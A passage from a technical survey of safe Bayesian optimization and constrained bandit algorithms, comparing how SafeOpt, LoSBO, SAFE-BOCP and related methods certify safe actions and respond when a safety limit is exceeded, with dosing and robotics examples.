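Virtual data points did better on six of the seven problems, but some of the differences are probably chance. On another problem, where Stenger and Abel's survey of the settings found no crashes, the two treatments should have performed alike, yet they scored 0.40 and 1.02 over ten runs. The large improvements on the two problems with two settings and 50 runs are more convincing.

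Marco and colleagues avoid invented scores by leaving crashes out of the performance model and putting them only in the safety model. This is cleaner, but it requires a second model and a search rule that uses both. An engineer can add virtual data points to an existing method without changing anything else, which is an advantage if the only goal is to avoid wasting experiments. A classifier that separates crashes from successes also needs a second model, and it ignores how close each success came to the limit.

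The latest variant uses no scores, even for successes. In *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026), a person chooses the better of two trials or reports a trial as a crash. The method, CrashPBO, adds a virtual comparison between every crash and every success, in which the success always wins. With 12 successes and 3 crashes, that makes 36 extra comparisons.

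In tests on artificial functions where about half of the settings crashed, CrashPBO cut the share of trials that crashed from 30% to 11% when each new trial was compared with the best so far, and final performance was slightly better. When the person compared two new trials each time, the share fell less, from 18% to 12%. In a test with a real pendulum, 4 of 20 attempts to swing it upright failed with CrashPBO, compared with 8 of 20 without crash reports. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in so few attempts, although tests with an extra weight on the pendulum also favoured CrashPBO, with 6 failures compared with 8.

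When both trials in a pair crash, CrashPBO records no preference between them, even though the person watching could often say which crash was worse. Recording that judgment would order the crashes by severity without any instrument or numeric scale. It might also help the search move away from the worst region first, though Menn and colleagues did not test this.

All these methods find the boundary partly by crossing it. Marco and colleagues therefore restrict their work to robots whose failures are "undesired but not catastrophic", and state that safety-critical applications must avoid failures completely. Menn and colleagues also do not guarantee safety, and define a crash as unwanted behaviour from which the system can recover. In their tests with a small quadcopter, a crashed backflip typically took 75 seconds, including the reset, and a successful one took 25.

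## What to do when an algorithm that assumes no violations observes one

A no-violation algorithm takes only actions it has certified as safe, and each certificate depends on assumptions about the safety function and the noise. If an assumption is wrong, the algorithm can certify an unsafe action, take it and receive a reading far above the limit. Several published algorithms would still treat the action as safe after that reading.

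### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known algorithm of this type, SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, and tested it on movie recommendation and spinal cord stimulation. Their version keeps performance above a minimum. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to safety functions separate from performance and used it to tune a quadrotor. The separation matters in robotics because a controller can follow a path accurately even when its commands exceed the motors' limits.

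For a harm that must stay at or below h, each round goes as follows:

1. The Gaussian process gives every action a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. SafeOpt forms the interval from μ − βσ to μ + βσ, where a larger β means more caution.
2. It intersects this interval with all earlier intervals for the same action, so it keeps only the values that every interval contains. For the starting safe actions, the first interval already excludes everything above h.
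3. It extends the safe set by the rule described earlier, using these upper bounds and a known cap L on the slope of the safety function.
4. Within the safe set, it looks for actions that could still turn out to be the best, and for actions whose readings could certify new ones.
5. Among all of these, it takes the action with the widest interval, then updates the model with the readings.

The guarantee depends on β. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* recommends

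β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

Here B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is. R describes the spread of the noise, λ is the noise variance the model assumes, and the matrix K records how similar the tested actions are. If B, L and R are correct and the starting actions are safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all the actions SafeOpt takes during the run are safe.

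### Candidate functions instead of intervals

Sridharan and Yoo assume that the true safety function belongs to a given class of candidates. Their algorithm first removes any candidate under which a starting action would be unsafe. A regression method then predicts the safety value of each action taken and is updated with the observation that follows. For each candidate, the algorithm adds up the squared differences between the candidate's values and these predictions, and it keeps the candidate as long as the total is within a fixed cap.

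Suppose toxicity is proportional to the dose, the limit is 1, and doses go up to 40 mg. The candidate slopes are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 per milligram, and doses up to 20 mg are safe under all four. The algorithm gives 20 mg, and the regression method predicts a toxicity of 0.4. The steepest candidate predicts 1.0, so its total grows by the squared difference, 0.36, in each round. If the cap is 1, this candidate is eliminated after three rounds, and doses up to 33 mg are safe under the other three.

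The algorithm takes only actions that are safe under all remaining candidates. To keep its losses low, it also uses a second learning method, which recommends actions that are safe under at least one candidate. A mapping then turns each recommendation into an action that is safe under all of the remaining candidates. For linear constraints, the mapping scales the recommended action towards zero until it is safe under all of them.

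### Inferring safety from losses

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies a learner that never observes the safety value. One of its examples is a power company that manages demand to cut costs and must not overload the grid. Each action is a list of numbers x, with expected loss μᵀx for an unknown μ and safety value μᵀMx for a known matrix M. The learner can therefore use what it learns about μ from its losses to work out which actions are safe.

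The Safe-LUCB algorithm begins by taking random actions from a small region that is safe for every μ whose length is at most a known number S. It then estimates μ by least squares and draws an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true μ with high probability. From then on, it chooses the action with the lowest optimistic loss among those that are safe for every vector in the ellipsoid.

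| | SafeOpt | Sridharan and Yoo | Amani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that every action taken is safe | At least 1 − δ | At least 1 − 3δ | At least 1 − δ |
| Safety function | RKHS norm at most B, slope at most L | One of the candidates | Linear, with a known link to the loss |
| Safety observation | Numeric reading | Numeric reading or yes-or-no report | None |
| Noise | Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with known spread | Any noise for which the regression method's total squared error stays within the cap | In the losses, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and known spread |
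| Starting point | At least one safe action | A set of actions that is safe in every situation | A region around zero, safe because of S |

### Two readings above the limit

Suppose the limit is 1 and the model predicts a safety value of 0.6 for some action, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The algorithm certifies an action if the predicted mean plus three model standard deviations is within the limit. Here that sum is 0.9, so the algorithm certifies the action and takes it.

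A reading differs from the prediction because of both model uncertainty and noise, so its predictive standard deviation is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.224. Model uncertainty accounts for a fifth of the predictive variance, so the update moves the mean a fifth of the way towards the reading and reduces the model's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.089.

| Reading | Distance from the prediction | New mean | New upper bound |
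|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.0 predictive standard deviations | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 1.8 | 5.4 predictive standard deviations | 0.84 | 1.11 |

The action stays certified after a reading of 1.05, but an algorithm that recalculates its bounds from scratch no longer certifies it after a reading of 1.8. The cutoff is about 1.26.

A yes-or-no report would be "above" in both cases. Updating on that report alone moves the mean to about 0.70 and the bound to about 0.97, so the action would stay certified even if the actual reading was 1.8.

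More reports would eventually reveal the problem, but a few "above" reports would mean little. If the true value were 0.9, the highest the original interval allows, 31% of readings would still be above the limit. At that value, a single reading of 1.8 or more would have a chance of only about 3 in a million. Eleven "above" reports in a row would be needed to match that improbability, and in a trial each could come from a different patient.

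### How each algorithm handles the reading

SGP-UCB, the algorithm in *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020), recomputes its safe set in each round after an initial exploration phase. With the bounds in the example, it would remove the action from that set after a reading of 1.8. The survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) calls the kind of intervals SGP-UCB uses "naive" and the kind SafeOpt uses "intersectional".

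SafeOpt would keep the action in its safe set. It intersects the action's old interval, 0.30 to 0.90, with the recalculated one, 0.57 to 1.11, which gives 0.57 to 0.90. The upper bound is still 0.90 despite the bad reading. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that SafeOpt needs a safe set that never shrinks, and that intersecting the intervals ensures this. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* gets the same result by keeping every action that was ever in the safe set.

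This makes sense if the assumptions hold, because then the true value almost certainly lies in every interval and a reading of 1.8 must be extreme noise. But if an assumption is false, the algorithm keeps the mistaken certificate and may repeat the action.

If a reading is high enough, the old and new intervals no longer overlap. In the example, this happens above about 3.44, nearly 13 predictive standard deviations from the prediction. SafeOpt's published steps don't cover the empty intersection that results. A program that stores only the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound, as in the survey's formulas, would keep running. After a reading of 4, it would hold a lower bound of 1.01 and an upper bound of 0.90. Because the width would be negative, the program would tend not to choose this action again, but it would still count the action as safe and use the upper bound of 0.90 to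 certify its neighbours.

Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm doesn't withdraw certificates either. Each candidate's total can only rise while the cap stays fixed, so a discarded candidate never returns. With fewer candidates left, it is easier for an action to be safe under all of them. A reading of 1.8 can remove candidates by influencing the regression method's later predictions, but it can't make a certified action uncertified.

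If the true function is missing from the class, the algorithm can eliminate every candidate. In the dosing example, suppose the true toxicity is 0.025 per milligram and the algorithm stays at 20 mg. The regression method's predictions settle at 0.5, while the two nearest candidates give 0.4 and 0.6. Each adds 0.01 to its total per round, so after a little over 100 rounds no candidate remains. Every action then passes the safety test, because no candidate is left to rate it as unsafe. The set of possible recommendations is also empty, so the program will probably stop with an error, but it is safer to check explicitly for an empty class than to rely on that error.

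Safe-LUCB recalculates its safe set every round, so it can drop an action, but only in response to the losses it observes. Suppose the expected loss is 0.3 per unit and the designers believe that the safety value is twice the loss. At 1.5 units, they expect a loss of 0.45 and a safety value of 0.9. If the true factor is four, the safety value is 1.8, but the losses still average 0.45. Even if someone learns of the harm from another source, the algorithm has no way to use that information. Its ellipsoid always contains its own estimate, so it is never empty and never shows that anything is wrong.

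*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) presents an algorithm that explores near a known safe action, estimates the safe set once, and then optimizes within that set for the rest of the run. It does not use readings taken after the exploration phase, so a later violation cannot change its estimate of the safe set.

### Why a large violation casts doubt on other actions

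Dropping the action after a reading of 1.8 is not an adequate response, because it leaves unchecked the assumptions used to certify that action and all the others.

A Gaussian process's standard deviation depends on where the readings were taken, not on their values. In the example, it therefore falls from 0.1 to 0.089 whether the reading is 1.05 or 1.8. The model's uncertainty shrinks even after a reading to which it assigned almost no probability. Suppose a second action has the same initial prediction of 0.6 and standard deviation of 0.1, and its safety value has a correlation of 0.3 with the first action's. The reading of 1.8 raises the second action's upper bound only from 0.90 to 0.97, so it stays certified.

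Suppose instead that the designers had allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model was overconfident and its standard deviation should have been 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities of overconfidence:

| Observation | Probability that the model was overconfident |
|---|---|
| None yet | 0.1% |
| A reading of 1.05 | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no report of "above" | 0.6% |
| A reading of 1.8 | 98% |

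The exact figures depend on the alternative model, and the calculation leaves out the possibility of a faulty instrument. But the difference between the readings is so large that other reasonable assumptions would lead to the same conclusion. For a no-violation algorithm, the size of a violation is probably most useful as evidence of whether the other certificates are still worth relying on. A yes-or-no report provides little such evidence.

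A reading within the limit can also be evidence against the model. If the model predicts 0 with the same uncertainties, a reading of 0.95 is 4.2 predictive standard deviations away. An operator who checks every reading against its prediction may therefore discover a wrong assumption before anyone is harmed.

### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The SafeOpt assumption most likely to fail is that the function's RKHS norm is at most B. Such a function can be thought of as a sum of bumps whose shape the designer has chosen. With the usual scaling, a single bump of height 10 has a norm of 10, and so does a sum of a hundred well-separated bumps of height 1. A function can therefore stay within a narrow range and still have a large norm. An engineer may know how strongly a machine can react, but can't work out B from that alone.

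In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report that every implementation they know of sets β to a constant, usually from 2 to 4, to avoid the problem. The factor of three in the example above is such a constant. With B = 10, β would be over 10 and the upper bound would be above 1.6, so the algorithm would never have certified the action.

They first tested whether β = 2 gives valid intervals. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, the true function left the interval at one or more points in 27% of the data sets. This share varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

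They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, for 20 rounds per run. They set the limits so that part of the range was unsafe, and started each run from known safe actions. For the versions that calculate β from B, they set δ to 0.01, so at most 1% of runs should have had a violation. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their alternative to SafeOpt. Final performance is 100% if the algorithm found the best action and 0% if its choice only just met the limit.

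| Algorithm | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

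With B = 2.5, 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had a violation, over 13 times the permitted rate of 1%. The average rate across functions is below 1%, so someone who looked only at the average would think the guarantee had held. The guarantee is supposed to hold for every function that meets the assumptions, and an operator has only one function and does not know which kind it is.

Choosing a very high B to be safe doesn't work well either. At twice the correct value, two thirds of the runs never got started, and even at the correct value, nearly a third didn't.

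Fiedler and colleagues also tested a model that assumed the function changed four times more slowly than it did. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, but only 943 violations in 10,000 runs for the worst function. The two figures can't both be right, because the average can't be higher than the worst case, but either would be far above 1%.

### Replacing the norm with a slope and a noise limit

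LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, changes only the way SafeOpt adds actions to the safe set. After a reading y at one action, it certifies every other action for which

y + E + L × distance ≤ h

where E is the largest error that a reading can have. If the limit is 1, the reading is 0.5, E is 0.2 and toxicity rises by at most 0.1 per milligram, LoSBO certifies every dose within 3 mg. The proof is short. The true value at the tested dose is at most 0.7, and it can rise by at most 0.3 over 3 mg. If L and E are correct, there are no violations at all, whereas SafeOpt only makes them improbable. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide where to search, but a poor model can only slow the search down.

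Fixed limits also make contradictions easier to spot. Suppose E is 0.6 in the earlier example. A reading of 1.05 means the true value is at least 0.45, which is consistent with a safe action. A reading of 1.8 means the true value is at least 1.2, so the action was unsafe. Because the algorithm had certified that action, L, E or the claim that the starting actions were safe must be false. Two readings also contradict the assumptions if they differ by more than 2E plus L times the distance between the actions. LoSBO's published steps include neither check, but both are easy to add.

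Noise can make a safe action look like a violation and trigger a costly emergency stop, so Fiedler and colleagues suggest setting E to twice the largest possible error. This also keeps the true value of every newly certified action far enough below the limit that no reading can exceed it if the assumptions hold. Even a yes-or-no report of "above" would then prove that an assumption was false.

L and E may be unknown too. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and argues that estimating a slope limit is about as hard as estimating the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) replies in effect that engineers can often derive L from physics or detailed simulations, but agrees that practitioners must judge this case by case. An engineer can at least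 discuss whether a motor's current could rise by more than 5 amperes per unit of some setting, while hardly anyone could discuss an RKHS norm in this way.

In the experiments, LoSBO received a slope limit calculated from the true function, with 10% added. The absence of violations therefore follows from the proof, and the experiments don't show how LoSBO would perform with a slope limit guessed by an engineer. Fiedler and colleagues also haven't proved that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect that in some cases it doesn't.

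LoSBO is also unsuitable for a trial that records only whether each patient had a dose-limiting toxicity. If g is the probability of a toxicity, a patient's result of 0 or 1 can differ from g by almost 1. The noise bound E would therefore have to be about 1, so LoSBO could never certify a new dose under a limit of 0.30.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but estimate it during the run. In each round, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the readings so far and calculates their norms. It sets aside the largest norms, at most about 80 with their settings, and uses the next largest as B. A neural network provides a minimum for B, and B never falls from one round to the next. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the estimate tightens.

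The estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions with norms between 1 and 10. In a small example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt had violations when its norm bound B was set to 1, and failed to find the best action in time when B was 25. The algorithm that uses the estimate found the best action without a violation. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum in 30 experiments, all of them safe.

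The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. With the paper's settings, the probability that every action is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound holds only with 99% confidence. A designer who needs a violation probability below 1% would have to choose stricter settings, which raise B and slow exploration.

The guarantee also requires the true function's norm to come from the same distribution as the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the process that generates real safety functions, so the random functions amount to a prior belief. If toxicity rises gently and then jumps at some dose, random functions fitted to readings from below the jump may not reflect it. The researchers' own example shows how sudden such a change can be, since an error multiplied by 0.9999 at every step dies out, but one multiplied by 1.0001 grows without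 limit.

The algorithm partly addresses this by estimating a separate norm for each small region around the tested actions, since the function is often roughest where it is unsafe. These local estimates allow faster exploration but give little information about how severe a violation would be.

Raising B after a violation may not be enough to correct earlier mistakes, because Tokmak and colleagues also intersect each interval with the previous ones. In the earlier example, doubling β from 3 to 6 after the reading of 1.8 gives an interval from 0.30 to 1.38, but intersecting it with the old interval brings the upper end back to 0.90.

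### A procedure after a violation

None of these algorithms includes a procedure for responding to a violation, but the way they work suggests one. The operator has to stop, return to the safe actions the algorithm started with, find out what went wrong, widen the model, and certify actions again from the beginning.

The operator should decide before the run which readings will stop it. One option is to stop at any reading more than four predictive standard deviations above its prediction. In the example, that means above 1.49, so a reading of 1.05 would not stop the run. If the model is correct, this rule produces a false alarm in about 3% of 1,000-round runs. Some events, such as a death in a trial, should stop the run regardless of the statistics. With yes-or-no reports, the operator can instead set a maximum number of "above" reports, but this rule takes longer to stop a run.

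The run then returns to the safe actions it started with, because their safety doesn't depend on anything the algorithm has learned. This step is only as reliable as the evidence that those actions are safe. If the violation happened at one of them, or if conditions have changed since someone established that they were safe, the operator needs a different fallback or has to end the run. Switching abruptly may also be dangerous, for example if a patient has to come off a drug gradually.

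Next, the operator tests whether noise or model error explains the reading, as far as possible without repeating the suspect action. Rerunning the assay on the same blood sample can reveal a misreading. If the second result is also high, either this patient is unusual or the model is wrong about the dose.

Past readings can help decide between these. If the model is correct, the gap between each reading and the prediction made beforehand, divided by the predictive standard deviation, should behave like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Over 30 readings, the squares of these scaled gaps should average 1, give or take about 0.5. An average of 2 would show that the model had been overconfident for some time. More readings at the starting actions can show whether the noise is larger than assumed, without exposing anyone to the suspect dose.

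The diagnosis also determines what extent the operator should record for the violation:

| Explanation for the reading of 1.8 | Best estimate of the true value | Extent of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| The instrument misread the sample | 0.60 | None |
| The model was right and the noise was extreme | 0.84 | None |
| The model's standard deviation should have been 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.63 |

If the noise was real variation between patients, the patient in the second row was still harmed.

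The operator then widens whichever assumption failed. If the noise assumption failed, the smoothness assumption can stay as it is. For example, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) provides intervals for SafeOpt under more general kinds of noise. If the model was wrong, the operator can raise B, allow a steeper slope or enlarge the class of candidates. With Safe-LUCB, the operator may need to start measuring the safety value directly. If the tests don't show which assumption failed, it is safer to widen both.

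Finally, the operator certifies actions again, beginning with the starting set. The operator keeps the valid readings, including the one from the violation, but throws out the old intervals, the earlier decisions to discard candidates and the old safe set, because they all depend on the failed assumption. The new safe set will usually be smaller. If toxicity at 10 mg is at most 0.7 and the slope limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per milligram, the highest certified dose falls from 13 mg to 11.5 mg.

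The original guarantee does not cover the new run. The operator chose the new assumptions after seeing data that contradicted the old ones, and there is no proof that the new ones are wide enough. Even if they are, two runs that each have a 5% chance of a violation have up to a 10% chance of at least one. Where another violation would be unacceptable, the operator should stay with the starting actions unless independent evidence supports the new assumptions. An operator willing to restart several times has in effect accepted some violations, and may do better with an algorithm that allows a limited amount of violation.

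## Using algorithms that permit violations and learn from them

An algorithm that permits violations needs some measure of how much violation is too much. It can add up the excess over all rounds, count the rounds with a violation, or charge a penalty for each unsafe action. These measures can rank the same runs in opposite orders:

| Run | Plain sum of g(x) − h | Clipped sum | Sum of squares | Rounds with a violation |
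|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round 5 above the limit, five rounds 1 below | 0 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Five rounds 1 above | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fifty rounds 0.1 above | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |

The clipped sum counts every safe round as zero. The sum of squares does too, but it also squares each excess.

### Adding up the excess

Much of the theory comes from online convex optimization, where a learner adjusts a list of numbers in each round and then sees the resulting loss. The usual way to respect a limit is to move the list back to the nearest allowed point after every adjustment, which can take a lot of computing. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (2011) avoids this by letting the learner break the limit in individual rounds, as long as the total

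(g(x₁) − h) + (g(x₂) − h) + … + (g(x_T) − h)

grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The average excess then shrinks towards zero. Researchers call this a long-term constraint.

In a plain sum, safe rounds cancel violations. If one patient's blood level is 5 units above the limit and five other patients are each 1 unit below it, the total is zero, but the five low readings do nothing for the patient who had the overdose. *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints* (2015) uses the phrase "no constraint violations" for any run whose total is at or below zero. A plain sum therefore suits a limit on money, like the revenue limit in *Conservative Bandits*, better than a limit on harm.

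*Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints* (Yuan and Lamperski, 2018) prevents cancelling by replacing each term with max(g(x) − h, 0). Its algorithm sets a penalty weight in proportion to the latest excess, so an excess of 5 pushes the next action back five times as hard as an excess of 1 where the slope is the same. In a small test, this algorithm stayed close to the boundary, while the 2011 algorithm swung back and forth across it.

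They also show that the sum of the squared excesses grows no faster than √T over T rounds. Leaving out constants, this bound is 100 after 10,000 rounds, so no single excess can be larger than 10. Their bound on the clipped sum for the same run is 1,000, which by itself would allow a single excess of 1,000. For a single smooth limit and a long enough run that starts close to the safe region, they show that the excess in every round is at most about T^(−1/6), so halving this bound takes 64 times as many rounds.

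Later algorithms have lower totals. *A Low Complexity Algorithm with O(√T) Regret and O(1) Constraint Violations* (2016) keeps the plain sum below a constant, however long the run. *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2021) lowers the clipped sum for a fixed limit. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) lowers it for limits that change from round to round, when the learner adjusts two numbers. Regret, the total loss compared with that of the best fixed action that meets the limit, grows like √T for every algorithm in the table.

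| Algorithm | Limit | Growth of the total | Average excess after 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, 2011 | Fixed and known | T^(3/4) | 0.1 |
| Plain sum, 2016 | Fixed and known | Constant | 0.0001 |
| Clipped sum, 2018 | Fixed and known | T^(3/4) | 0.1 |
| Clipped sum, 2021 | Fixed and known | T^(1/4) | 0.001 |
| Clipped sum, 2026, two numbers | Changing, revealed after each round | T^(1/3) | 0.002 |

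A small average does not rule out a severe violation. Balasundaram and colleagues prove that the clipped sum over T rounds is at most 4GD × T^(1/3), where G caps the slope of the limit functions and D is the greatest distance between two actions. Under their assumptions, one violation can't exceed G × D. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound is 40GD, which allows 40 violations of the largest possible size.

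Some bounds cover only the expected total violation, which is an average over possible runs. *Noise-Adaptive High-Probability Regret Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) explains how weak such a bound can be for a single run. If the expected total is 100, the standard argument (Markov's inequality) shows only that the total stays below 2,000 with 95% probability. The paper's formula for per-round violation also adds together the amounts above and below each limit before clipping negative values to zero, so a dose whose kidney toxicity is 5 above its limit and whose nausea score is 5 below its limit would count as safe.

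Good results for one group can also offset harm to another in the total. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) bounds the total separately over chosen subsets of the rounds. If one subset contains all the rounds for teenage users, good results for adults can't offset harm to teenagers. In its method, a decision-maker accepts actions whose predicted value exceeds the limit by up to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is 0.1.

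### Adding up the excess when the limit is unknown

Most of these algorithms require the full safety function, either beforehand or after each round, which is impossible in a trial. Sridharan and Yoo give a second version of their algorithm that uses only noisy safety readings for the chosen action. It chooses actions that are safe under at least one remaining candidate for the safety function, whereas their no-violation version requires actions to be safe under all remaining candidates.

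In the earlier dosing example, the candidate slopes are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 per milligram and the limit is 1. The no-violation version starts at 20 mg or below. If higher doses work better, the second version starts at 40 mg, because that dose is safe under the two lowest slopes. Suppose the regression method predicts toxicity correctly and the cap on squared differences is again 1:

| True slope | Doses above the limit | Total excess |
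|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Seven rounds at 40 mg, each 0.2 above | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | One round at 40 mg, 1.0 above, then one at 33 mg, 0.65 above | 1.65 |

The algorithm corrects the larger violation sooner because a reading far from a candidate's prediction rules out that candidate faster. But if the slope is 0.05, the first patient still experiences twice the permitted toxicity.

Sridharan and Yoo prove a bound on the plain sum that grows roughly like √T for linear safety functions. The bound should also hold for the clipped sum, because their proof adds up the gaps between the highest and lowest remaining candidates at each action taken, and an action that is safe under one of those candidates can exceed the limit by at most that gap.

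### Limiting how often violations happen

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, limit the share of rounds with a violation. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, chooses actions as SafeOpt does, but it adjusts the caution factor β according to how many violations have happened so far instead of relying on a correct bound on the safety function's norm. This adjustment uses online conformal prediction, a general technique that widens or narrows a model's intervals in response to its recent errors.

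Suppose the designer allows violations in 30% of 50 rounds, or 15 in total. SAFE-BOCP keeps a running number c, which starts at 0 here, and an update rate η, which is 2 here. It then works as follows:

1. It calculates a stricter working target, (Tα − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η)/(T − 1), where α is the permitted rate and c₁ is the starting value of c. Here the working target is 27.6%.
2. It certifies every action whose upper bound, μ + βσ, is within the limit, and always includes the known safe starting actions.
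3. It takes one of these actions and records 1 if the reading is above the limit or 0 if it isn't.
4. It adds η × (record − working target) to c. A violation raises c by 1.45, and a safe round lowers it by 0.55.
5. It sets β so that a normal distribution has a share c of its probability within β standard deviations of the mean. If c is 0.9, β is 1.64. If c is 0 or less, β is 0, and the algorithm certifies every action whose predicted mean is within the limit. If c is 1 or more, it allows only the starting actions.

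After a violation at c = 0, the algorithm spends one round on the starting actions. If each following round is safe, β is 1.64, then 0.45, then 0. After three safe rounds, the algorithm is back at its least cautious setting, whether it exceeded the limit by 0.01 or 50.

If the readings are exact and the starting actions are safe, this procedure keeps the number of violations at or below 15 for any safety function, because c rises with each violation and the next action must be safe once c reaches 1. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every target above zero, but their proof needs a positive working target, which with the settings above means a permitted rate above 3%. A rate of 1% would allow half a violation in 50 rounds, which in practice means none. Without assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee zero violations once it leaves the starting actions.

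When readings are noisy, SAFE-BOCP also counts readings within a margin below the limit as violations. The margin is large enough that noise is unlikely to hide any violation during the run. For 25 rounds, 90% confidence and normal noise, it is about 2.6 noise standard deviations. With a limit of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, every reading above about 0.47 counts. SAFE-BOCP then guarantees at least a 90% probability that the violation rate stays within the target. False alarms make the algorithm more cautious, which slows the search but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

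The designer has to know how likely large errors are. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from samples of the noise, though relying on an estimate reduces confidence somewhat further. In the 25-round example, limiting this further loss to 5% would take about 85,000 samples, so the method is practical only where noise is very easy to measure.

### Tests of SAFE-BOCP and the role of size

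Zhang and colleagues first tested SAFE-BOCP on an artificial problem, using a model that assumed the safety function varied three times more slowly than it really did. SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run, while SAFE-BOCP stayed within its 30% target throughout. SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% of the best possible result by round 20, and SafeOpt reached 94.5% by round 25.

With a correct model and a target violation rate of 10% over 20 rounds, SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% of the best result, while SafeOpt reached about 83% with no violations. Allowing violations therefore improved the result very little when SafeOpt's assumptions were true.

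They also recommended 100 films to each of ten users from the MovieLens data. Any rating below 4 out of 5 was a violation, so a film rated 1 counted the same as a film rated 3. SafeOpt missed its target of zero violations, while SAFE-BOCP met each of the targets they tried. In simulations of a chemical reactor with noisy readings, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because it then used a wider safety margin.

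The guarantee doesn't depend on the size of a violation, but the size still affects which actions the algorithm certifies. Suppose the limit is 1 and the model predicts 0.6 for each of two similar actions, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If an exact measurement of one action gives 1.05, the prediction for the other rises to 0.96, which the algorithm still certifies at its least cautious setting. If the measurement gives 1.8, the prediction rises to 1.56, and the algorithm no longer certifies the other action.

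A noisy reading has less influence. In the earlier example, a reading of 1.8 moved the mean only to 0.84, with a standard deviation of 0.089. With β at 1.64, the upper bound is 0.99, so SAFE-BOCP could take the same action again two rounds after the violation. Operators who use SAFE-BOCP should therefore add the stopping rule described earlier.

A designer could also replace the record of 0 or 1 with a severity score between 0 and 1. If the readings are exact, the same proof would then cap the total severity, rather than the number of violations, at 15. The scoring requires a known worst case that scores 1, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this change.

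### Charging for every violation

Averages can hide serious harm even when the algorithm counts every patient. Suppose drug A cures half of patients and harms none, while drug B cures everyone and harms everyone. If at most 30% of 1,000 patients may be harmed, the plan with the most cures gives B to 300 people and A to the rest. It cures 650 people, while giving everyone A cures 500. Giving each patient a 30% chance of receiving B keeps expected harm within the limit in every round, but about 300 people are still harmed.

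Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk*, use this kind of example to argue for a separate penalty in each round. With clinical trials in mind, they score an algorithm by the sum over rounds of

max(r* − r(x), g(x) − h)

where r(x) is the average reward of action x and r* is the highest average reward of any safe action. Every patient who receives B now costs 0.7, and neither the cure nor other patients' good results can reduce that.

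They applied this to doses from a phase II trial of a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, with a 21% limit on infections. The best safe dose is 75 mg. The last column shows the result of their formula for each dose.

| Dose | Response rate | Infection rate | Penalty per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | 0.109 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | 0.129 |
| 75 mg | 46.9% | 18.4% | 0 |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | 0.004 |
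| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | 0.083 |

The placebo has a higher penalty than the unsafe 300 mg dose because the formula weights a missed response the same as an extra infection. A designer who considers infections worse could multiply the excess by a weight. That would change the algorithm's score but not its choices, because the algorithm doesn't use the penalty to pick actions.

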